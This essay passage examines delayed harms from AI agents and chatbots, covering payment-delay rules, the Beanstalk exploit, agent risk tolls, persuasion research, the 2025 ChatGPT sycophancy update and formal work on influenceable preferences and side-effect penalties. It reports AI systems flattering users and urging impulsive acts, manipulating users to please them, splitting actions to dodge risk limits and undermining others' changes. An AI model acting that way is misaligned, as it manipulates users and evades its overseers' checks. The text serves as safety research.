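The firm may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must release the payment as soon as it decides the payment should go ahead, and it can't hold every suspicious payment until the last day. It owes the payer any interest and charges caused by the delay, so a false alarm can cost it money. The FCA warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious.

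This power would help with only some of an AI agent's mistakes. If an agent pays an honest supplier ten times too much, the bank can't use the power because nobody has been dishonest. A payment might qualify if a fraudster had used hidden instructions to trick the agent into making it. But the power doesn't cover card payments that the seller initiates, which include many online purchases.

### A day in which nobody stopped the theft

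Users of Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, could vote on changes to the program that held their deposits, and the program carried out approved changes automatically. In an emergency, a two-thirds majority could pass a change after an automatic waiting period of 24 hours from when it was proposed. According to *Explained*, an analysis by the security company Halborn, the wait was meant to give people a chance to prevent attacks.

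In April 2022, an attacker proposed a change that would send the project's funds to the attacker. The proposal apparently went unnoticed. The next day, the attacker took out more than $1 billion in flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. Depositing the borrowed money gave the attacker 79% of the votes. In that same transaction, the attacker passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans.

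*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by Beanstalk's development team, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beanstalk's own currency. The team paused the system only after the theft, then offered to let the attacker keep 10% if they returned the rest (Fortune, 2022).

The 24-hour waiting period also started too early. It ran from the proposal, when the attacker was still far short of a majority, and gmhacker.eth points out in *Hack Analysis* that there was no delay between the vote and its execution. Anyone who watched only the vote count would have seen little reason to worry until it was too late to act. A delay after the vote would have made the danger visible while the funds were still there. It would also have ruled out flash loans, because the attacker had to repay them in the same transaction.

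A longer delay helps only if someone checks for new proposals during it. If a reviewer checks once a week and the waiting period is one day, a malicious proposal submitted at a random time has a one-in-seven chance of being seen before the period ends. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid review entirely by submitting just after a check. With daily checks, the reviewer sees every proposal in time, but must still recognise the harmful ones and have the power to block them.

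Under the UK rules, a firm can delay a payment only after finding grounds for suspicion, and only in order to investigate. The drawback is that a fraudulent payment gets no extra delay if nobody suspects it by the first deadline. Beanstalk's delay applied to every emergency proposal, suspicious or not, but did not ensure that anyone would examine it.

### Rules for agents that trade and buy

A US broker that lets an AI agent trade must follow the same rules as for any other technology, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The Market Access Rule covers orders from anyone who trades through a broker's connection, so the broker's limits apply to an agent's orders too. FINRA also lists risks specific to agents, such as acting without human approval or beyond the user's intentions. It suggests, without adding new requirements,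 that firms consider how to track agents' actions and where to require human involvement.

Payment companies have focused on proving what the user authorised. Google has handed its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards. Version 0.2 lets an agent pay while the user is absent, for instance to buy tickets as soon as they go on sale. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates that version's release to 28 April 2026.

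The AP2 specification uses two linked digital records called mandates, one for what the agent is buying (the checkout mandate) and one for the payment (the payment mandate). Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that when the checkout is final, the mandates become "closed" and record authorisation for a specific amount. Tampering with them leaves traces, and both sides can use them as evidence in a later dispute over the purchase.

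Checking a mandate can prevent a purchase the user never authorised. It is less useful when the user authorised the purchase but can no longer afford it. Suppose someone tells an agent in January to buy concert tickets for up to $300 whenever they go on sale, then loses their job in March. If the tickets go on sale in April and the authorisation is still valid, the purchase will match it. ReGuard's designers proposed checking the bank balance to catch such purchases. Without a check on the total, purchases under several valid authorisations can also add up to more than the user can pay.

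Payment networks are still working out how to recognise agents and handle their mistakes. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work on a shared framework that would link each agent to a verified person or business, assess its security and behaviour, and monitor it continuously, according to RTTNews' *Ant International, Mastercard, Visa Collaborate On Know-Your-Agent Framework* (2026). etailment's *Gemeinsame Prüfregeln für Shopping-Agenten angekündigt* notes that the announcement doesn't cover liability or disputes over wrong purchases. On 18 November, Visa extended its tests of agent payments to merchants and their payment providers, with more than 140 participants. Mastercard's chief executive said the market is in its early days and volumes are not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

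Some buyers have a remedy after the purchase. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports that American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network. This compensates the customer without necessarily cancelling the purchase. A German retail association quoted by etailment expects an agent's order to count as the user's own and consumers to keep their legal right to withdraw from it. The user can reverse the purchase this way only if they notice it before the withdrawal period ends.

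### Charging an agent for risk

Another proposal is to put a price on each action's risk before the agent takes it. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the agent a risk budget and deducts a toll for every action with outside effects:

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

The safe default is a more cautious version of the same action, such as drafting a payment for approval instead of sending it. A contract fixes it in advance, so that the agent's operator can't choose whichever comparison gives the lowest toll. The function ρ turns a range of possible losses into one number. The paper's main example is

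ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γL)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes and a higher γ gives more weight to large losses. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of losing $10,000, while drafting it can lose nothing. The average loss is $100. With γ = 0.0002 per dollar, the toll is $310.

An agent with a budget of $1,000 could make three such payments. The toll for a fourth would exceed the $70 left, so the gate would block it, replace it with the draft or ask a human. Because exact tolls are hard to calculate, the gate charges a cautious upper estimate. Chen proves that if all these estimates are high enough, the true tolls of the actions the gate allows never add up to more than the initial budget. The budget limits the risk the agent takes but doesn't cap the money it can lose, so if the first payment goes wrong, the loss is still $10,000.

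The paper's tolls also make it pointless to split a large action into small ones. Each toll is the amount by which the action increases Φ(E), a fixed function of the total exposure so far, E. Suppose Φ(E) = E²/100,000, with amounts in euros. Starting from zero exposure, one order of €6,000 incurs a toll of €360. Five orders of €1,200 incur tolls of €14.40, €43.20, €72, €100.80 and €129.60, which also total €360. If the gate priced each small order as though it were the first, the five tolls would total only €72.

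The result holds within what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, such as one company's purchases in one currency over a set period. An agent could still pay less by spreading its orders over several companies or periods, so the contract has to group related activity. The gate also needs up-to-date exposure figures before it prices the next action, and Knight's monitoring screen couldn't have supplied them.

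A companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), tests a version of the system on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. It sorts actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding records and making payments below a fixed cap incur no toll, because their safe default is the action itself. An agent could therefore avoid the toll on a large refund by splitting it into many ones below the cap, unless the contract adds them together. Chen leaves to another paper the proof that such grouping resists manipulation.

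The budget needed to release half of the agent's authority to act varied by a factor of 22 across the four settings, so a budget that suits one may be far too tight or too loose for another. In a test on a live database, three language models caused no losses when the budget was low. This is weak evidence that the prices are right, because a gate with a low budget refuses most risky actions however they are priced. The models differed in how many more actions they proposed after a refusal.

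Chen doesn't claim that tolls improve an agent's results overall. The safe default can also cause harm, for example when an invoice stays in drafts until the supplier cuts off deliveries. The toll can include that harm only if the underlying model predicts the supplier's reaction. The toll also counts losses only up to a fixed horizon. If the horizon is 30 days and the supplier waits 60 before cutting off deliveries, the calculation assigns no loss to leaving the invoice unpaid.

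## Chatbots that change what people believe and do

A conversation leaves no record of how far it has changed someone's mind, whereas a broker can add up an agent's orders because each one has a size and a price. Suppose a user tells a chatbot every evening about a quarrel with their brother. Each reply is sympathetic, and none recommends doing anything. After a month, the user sends the brother a letter ending all contact. To prevent the letter, a filter would have had to recognize during those evenings that the conversations were leading toward a break.

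The relevant state is the user's mind, but the chatbot receives only what the user types. An insulin pump can't measure everything it needs either, but new glucose readings soon correct its estimates. People also respond differently, so a reply that calms one user may make another angrier. ReGuard advised a simulated driver with one of two fixed personalities, whereas a public chatbot talks to all kinds of people.

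The usual fallback, having the chatbot stop responding, is also weak. It prevents further influence but doesn't restore what the user believed before. How much that matters depends on how long the change in belief lasts.

### How long a changed belief lasts

An early experiment found that a single conversation could have a lasting effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes. In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief had not changed significantly when the researchers asked again after ten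 days and after two months.

The journal *Science* has since attached a warning to the paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. The researchers reported these problems themselves, and their corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, appeared in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20% and stays down for two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

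Chatbots' effects on political opinions have proved less durable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. For spoken conversations about party preferences, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported an effect of only 0.8% after one week.

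Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

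If opinions drifted back at a constant rate, an effect that fell to 40% of its original size after one month would fall to 0.01% after ten, but about 14% remained in the 2026 study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of a change fades within weeks or months while a small part lasts much longer. Much of the earlier opinion therefore returns once the chatbot goes silent, but too slowly to help someone who is about to act on the new one.

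Lasting changes in belief can also be beneficial. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments on conspiracy theories that arose after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot lowered belief in these theories by about seven points. After a second attempt on Trump, two months after the first, people who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of expecting a cover-up. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive. A filter that blocked every lasting change in belief would have blocked these conversations.

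### Actions outlast the opinions behind them

In their final experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than a control group and 15 pence more than people who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but participants had already made their first donations.

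So the point of no return comes when the person acts, even if the belief behind the act would have faded by itself. In the example of the quarrel, it comes when the user posts the letter. The recovery window opens with the conversation that settles the person's decision, and it may last minutes or months. The chatbot may never receive any information that the person acted.

How much a chatbot changes people's opinions doesn't reliably predict how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the two effects were uncorrelated. A filter that estimated a user's opinion perfectly could therefore still miss conversations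 that lead to action.

The effects can also pass through other people. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave patients a chatbot link for an outpatient visit, which expired right after the visit. An effect on clinical testing persisted at visits three to six months later, although the patients didn't visit more or less often. The paper suggests that patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, or that one exposure changed what they asked their doctors for. If the second explanation is right, the chatbot affected testing through requests patients made to their doctors months later, which wouldn't appear in any record of its conversations.

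### What a check on each reply can limit

Factual claims seem to be the most useful thing for a filter to count in the text, since it can't observe users' beliefs. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

The researchers then slowed one model down to the pace of a human debater, with replies of about 50 words sent after about 90 seconds. It made about 12 claims per conversation, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had trained against the AI. Like a broker's cap on total exposure, such a limit works without a model of the user's mind. However, it makes the chatbot slower and less informative for everything else people use it for, and it still leaves an effect of roughly ten points.

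A fact-checking filter would help with a different part of the problem. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so the filter would remove some of what persuaded people. Users can't reliably do this checking themselves. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the other side had made things up. But accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones, so a chatbot that presented only true facts from one side of an argument would pass the filter and still change minds.

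Tailoring arguments to the individual added at most one percentage point in each of the 2025 experiments, so withholding personal information from the model would achieve less than many people expect.

In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, which added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models. A filter could instead use such predictions to flag replies that are likely to shift opinions strongly. However, the predictor was trained on ratings that people gave right after the conversation, so it would not predict whether the change lasts or what people go on to do.

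### Effects that build up over weeks

A test with one conversation can miss the effects of repeated chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their initial levels on these measures.

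The participants chose how long to talk, however, so loneliness may have led them to talk longer rather than the reverse. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Its random assignments give firmer evidence. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than free conversations did, but less dependent on the chatbot.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to express emotions, confide in the user and show interest in a bond. The 2,028 UK adults in the study each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

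In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, participants grew sadder when conversations ended, and the increase was larger with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health compared with the distant ones.

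The averages hide large differences between people, which is what makes the dynamics so hard for a filter to model.

| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Liked the chatbot more and grew more attached | 45.2% |
| Liked it less but grew more attached | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and grew less attached | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without growing attached | 13.8% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the second row as a sign of developing dependence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the relationship-seeking versions had no effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later. A developer who tested these versions only in single sessions would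 have seen that people found them appealing, but would have missed the attachment that developed over repeated use.

Findings on companion chatbots also depend on the length of the study. In the seven-day study *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot were less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Using the chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and people who are already unhappy may seek out companion chatbots, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the randomised trials.

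Small shifts in opinion could add up, by arithmetic like that of the insulin pump. Suppose a daily conversation moves an opinion by half a point, and 3% of the accumulated shift fades each day. At that rate, 40% of a single shift remains after a month, as in the GPT-4o follow-up. The total shift reaches about 10 points after 30 daily conversations, then approaches 16.7 points, where the daily fading equals the daily gain. A filter that checks each conversation separately and tolerates shifts of up to 5 points would never intervene.

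The calculation assumes that every conversation is as effective as the first. The declining appeal in the trial by Kirk and colleagues makes this doubtful, but even if the effect of each conversation halved, the total would still reach about 5 points in a month. The filter could detect this only if it kept a running total across sessions, as the pump does for insulin.

### ChatGPT's sycophancy update

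In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The results were generally good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

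None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

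| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | Release begins |
| Friday 25 April | Release complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

The rollback finished about five days after the release began, which was quick compared with the software cases. It reversed the change to the model, but it couldn't withdraw advice that people had already read or undo what they had done because of it.

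The A/B test served as the first stage of a staged release. At that stage, CrowdStrike's faulty file would have exposed itself by crashing the first computers it reached, but sycophancy produced good ratings, which seemed to support continuing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

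OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B tests look good, and that volunteers would sometimes try models first. These measures examine a model before release and don't include a running record of risk for each user, which the half-point example would require.

Keeping a record of a user's chats has drawbacks. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes. A developer could give the history only to a separate monitor, not to the model that talks to the user, but the monitor would still hold a detailed account of the user's private life.

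### Whose preferences define failure

Even with such a record, the filter would need a failure set. If that set were whatever the user objects to, the filter could prevent failures by changing the user until they no longer object. The letter to the brother would then count as a success if the user had come to approve of it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests, and it isn't clear which version of Alice should decide.

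The standard model of reinforcement learning scores each action with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each value of θ its own reward function R_θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score being shown one at −100. Seeing one would make him a believer, and he would then score each one after that at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories then totals −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. If the system maximizes the total over three or more steps, it does best by converting him.

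A longer horizon helped filters catch more harm in the earlier cases, but here it can lead a system to cause harm. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of models in which the change in the person is permanent. They prove that if the changed person would give higher scores on average, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. A short horizon is also unsafe. A system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later.

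The paper compares eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores any objections from before the change |
| Those the person has at the start | Can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
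| Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out helping people improve on that path |
| Those of each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| One set that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
| All those the person could come to have | May permit nothing except doing nothing |

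Training on human ratings can resemble the second row, because people rate a reply after it has affected them, as they did with OpenAI's thumbs-up signal. The third row can also change people, though it looks safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that helps him become a poet changes him into someone who wishes it hadn't.

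Carroll and colleagues propose the last row themselves. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to preferences θ, and the condition covers every θ the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system should choose one that no other policy beats for some θ without being worse for another. A filter built on this rule would permit influence only if the person before the change and the person after it both preferred it to no influence. In Bob's case this leaves only doing nothing, since his present self objects.

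The rule also needs a neutral way of doing nothing. Someone who has grown attached to a companion chatbot may find its silence painful, so switching it off influences that person further. The filters for office agents had a similar problem, because halting an agent left scheduled jobs running.

The mathematics also doesn't determine which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. The experiment by Costello and colleagues is close to the reverse of Bob's case, because the chatbot talked believers out of their theories. Most people would judge the two cases differently because of whether the beliefs are true and how the chatbot argued, and the scores don't measure either.

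Two further papers discuss how changing preferences complicate alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so checking that a system satisfies their expressed preferences can't show whether it respects them or shapes what they want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences also shift over time, and argues that developers need to understand why before deciding whether a system should follow a shift. Perhaps it should if the person has thought more carefully, but not if they were briefly inattentive.

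Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best outcome will work in every case, but they are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. This suggests limiting a filter's failure set to things most versions of a person would reject, such as deception, rather than basing it on a complete account of what is good for them.

### Small shifts across a population

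Some influence is too small to detect in any one person, because people's answers to the same question vary from day to day. Across a large group, this random variation averages out. The table shows how many people a developer would need in each of two groups, one with the chatbot version under test and one without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in opinion. It assumes opinions are measured on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, and uses the usual 5% significance level.

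| Average shift | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 98 |
| 5 points | 392 |
| 1 point | 9,800 |
| 0.1 points | 980,000 |

A service with hundreds of millions of users could detect even the smallest of these shifts if it randomly assigned people to groups and asked them about their opinions. Without a comparison group, it couldn't separate the chatbot's influence from that of the news or people's ordinary changes of mind.

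Shifts this small can matter because so many people use the same model. Human advisers have different leanings, which partly cancel out, but if a single model leans one way, it pushes all its users in the same direction. In an election with ten million voters, persuading one voter in a hundred to switch from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 200,000 votes. Every message could be polite and accurate, and easily pass any filter that checks messages.

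Population-level measurement can also find harms that are large but rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, lead them to adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. The first kind was the most common, and severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases daily.

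The analysis found patterns similar to the quarrel example. In some conversations, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account and recommended what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and told users when to send them, and users appeared to send them almost unchanged. Some users later regretted sending the messages and said they hadn't sounded like them.

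Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. The same pattern misled OpenAI, and it means a filter can't treat user approval as a sign of safety. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell why. The models, the users who send feedback, or their trust in AI may have changed.

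Privacy rules restricted the study to one conversation at a time. It mostly measured the potential for harm, because the text rarely shows what users value or what they did next. It also couldn't follow users across conversations, so a month of daily chats with mildly sympathetic replies would count as 30 harmless conversations. Randomised trials like that of Kirk and colleagues can detect effects that build up in this way, because researchers question the same people repeatedly. A developer can then change the model for everyone, but a four-week trial produces its results only after four weeks. If the model is already public, other users will have been acting on its advice throughout.

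## What guaranteed-safe AI would have to model

A trial can measure a chatbot's effects only after people have experienced them. Some researchers want developers to prove, before an AI system acts, that it will stay safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

They argue that tests alone can't support guarantees over long periods, because circumstances change. A self-driving car might complete a million test miles without a fault, but that result loses its value if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A proof would also have to account for this diffuse effect of the cars, which would require a model of how drivers react.

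### Three parts of a guarantee

Guaranteed-safe AI has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A safety filter has the same parts on a smaller scale.

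| Guaranteed-safe AI | Safety filter | Car and lorry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Dynamics with a bounded disturbance | Speed, distance, and brakes that deliver 4 to 5 m/s² |
| Safety specification | Failure set | Touching the lorry |
| Verifier | Computation of the value function | Braking at 50 m is always early enough |
| Backup system | Fallback policy | Full braking |

In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set is useful when nobody knows the probabilities. The car's designer only has to say how weak the brakes could be, not how likely they are to be weak. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result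 lies in a permitted range.

The verifier can run once before deployment or check outputs during operation, as a safety filter does. Dalrymple and colleagues intend the plan for much more than single machines. Their examples range from an AI that translates program code to one that designs climate interventions and proves that they will stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Translated code can be compared with the original the same day, but the climate takes decades to respond.

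The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. It sets no time limit on these effects, so for the chatbot that sympathised with a user every evening, the model would have to include the letter to the brother a month later.

### How a guarantee weakens with time

Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε = 0.001 of being wrong at each step. Adding these probabilities gives a simple limit. Over n steps, the chance of at least one error is at most nε. Dalrymple and colleagues give a somewhat tighter version, in which a property proved in the model holds in reality with a probability of at least

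(1 − ε)ⁿ

This version requires the chance of an error to stay below ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. The simple sum holds without that condition.

| Steps | Example | Error limit from the sum | Error limit from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5 seconds at ten steps a second | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 720 | 30 days at one step an hour | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 8,760 | A year at one step an hour | none (the sum exceeds 1) | 0.9998 |

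These are upper limits, so the actual chance of error may be lower, and many model errors would do no harm. Still, a guarantee that allows a 72% chance of error is of little use. To bring the limit for 720 steps down to 0.05, the model would need an error rate of about 0.00007 per step, which is 14 times lower. Longer steps don't avoid the problem, because thirty daily steps give a limit of 0.03 only if the model predicts a whole day as reliably as it predicted an hour.

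A car's filter works even on a long drive because it measures the distance to the lorry again at every step, which removes the accumulated drift in its prediction. At ten steps a second, the car takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If the predicted distance drifts by up to 5 cm per step, the error after an hour without a measurement could be 1.8 km. With a new measurement at every step, the forecast has to hold only for the four seconds the car needs to stop. The drift over those 40 steps is at most 2 m, so the filter can allow for it by braking 2 m earlier, however long the drive.

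This works because each measurement arrives while there is still time to brake. Suppose instead that an agent cancels a delivery of medicine, the supplier can't reinstate it, and a hospital runs out 30 days later. New stock figures on day 10 may improve the forecast, but they can't restore the delivery. If there is no other remedy, the forecast made before the cancellation had to be accurate for all 720 hours.

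If the hospital can order from another supplier until day 20, the agent's filter can wait for better information. A forecast made on day 20 has to cover only the last 10 days, or 240 steps, so the sum falls to 0.24. A longer recovery window therefore reduces the sum, as a more accurate model would.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is wrong and switching to a backup when they appear. This catches errors that become visible early, but if the model is wrong only about what happens on day 30, all the readings will match its predictions until then.

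People are the hardest part to predict. The proposal is to give the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the verifier to check every one, much as in Bajcsy and Fisac's worst-case game. For a delayed effect, the set must cover weeks of reactions, including people's reactions to one another. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of social behaviour can't be as rigorous as models of sensors, and allow one system to combine both. But if the harm depends on what other people do, even a perfect sensor model can't make up for poor predictions of their behaviour.

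### Comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing

A specification normally has to list the failures, and nobody can list every delayed harm in advance. Researchers who study side effects try to avoid needing a list by penalising the difference between the world after the agent's actions and a baseline, such as a world in which the agent did nothing. The same idea appears in plans for guaranteed-safe AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a British research programme, gives an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification.

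Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The weight β sets how much side effects count. The function d measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state of the world. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more.

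The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back because the vase would have broken if the agent hadn't acted.

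Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step removes both incentives, but it misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later, the vase is intact whether or not the agent acted. When the vase falls off the end, doing nothing at that moment would not have saved it, so the agent never receives a penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore run two simulations forward after every action. One begins from the state the action led to, and the other from the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for that step. In both, the agent does nothing from then on. Each simulation receives a value for each goal, such as reaching a particular state:

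RV = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V₀ is how well the agent could still reach the goal at the start of the simulation, V₁ is the same measure one step later, and so on. γ is again the discount factor. The penalty for each goal is how much lower RV is with the action than without it, and d is the average penalty over all goals.

If the only goal is an intact vase, V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the agent doesn't put the vase on the belt, RV is 1. If it does and the vase breaks two steps later, RV is (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². The penalty is the difference, γ², or about 0.98 with γ = 0.99. Comparing only the next state would give a penalty of zero, because the vase is still whole at that point.

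If the vase breaks after n steps, the penalty is γⁿ. With the same γ, the penalty for a break after 720 steps is only 0.0007, so the agent would mostly ignore it. With γ = 0.999, the penalty would be 0.49. As with a learned safety filter, the designer has to choose a discount factor that suits the longest delay.

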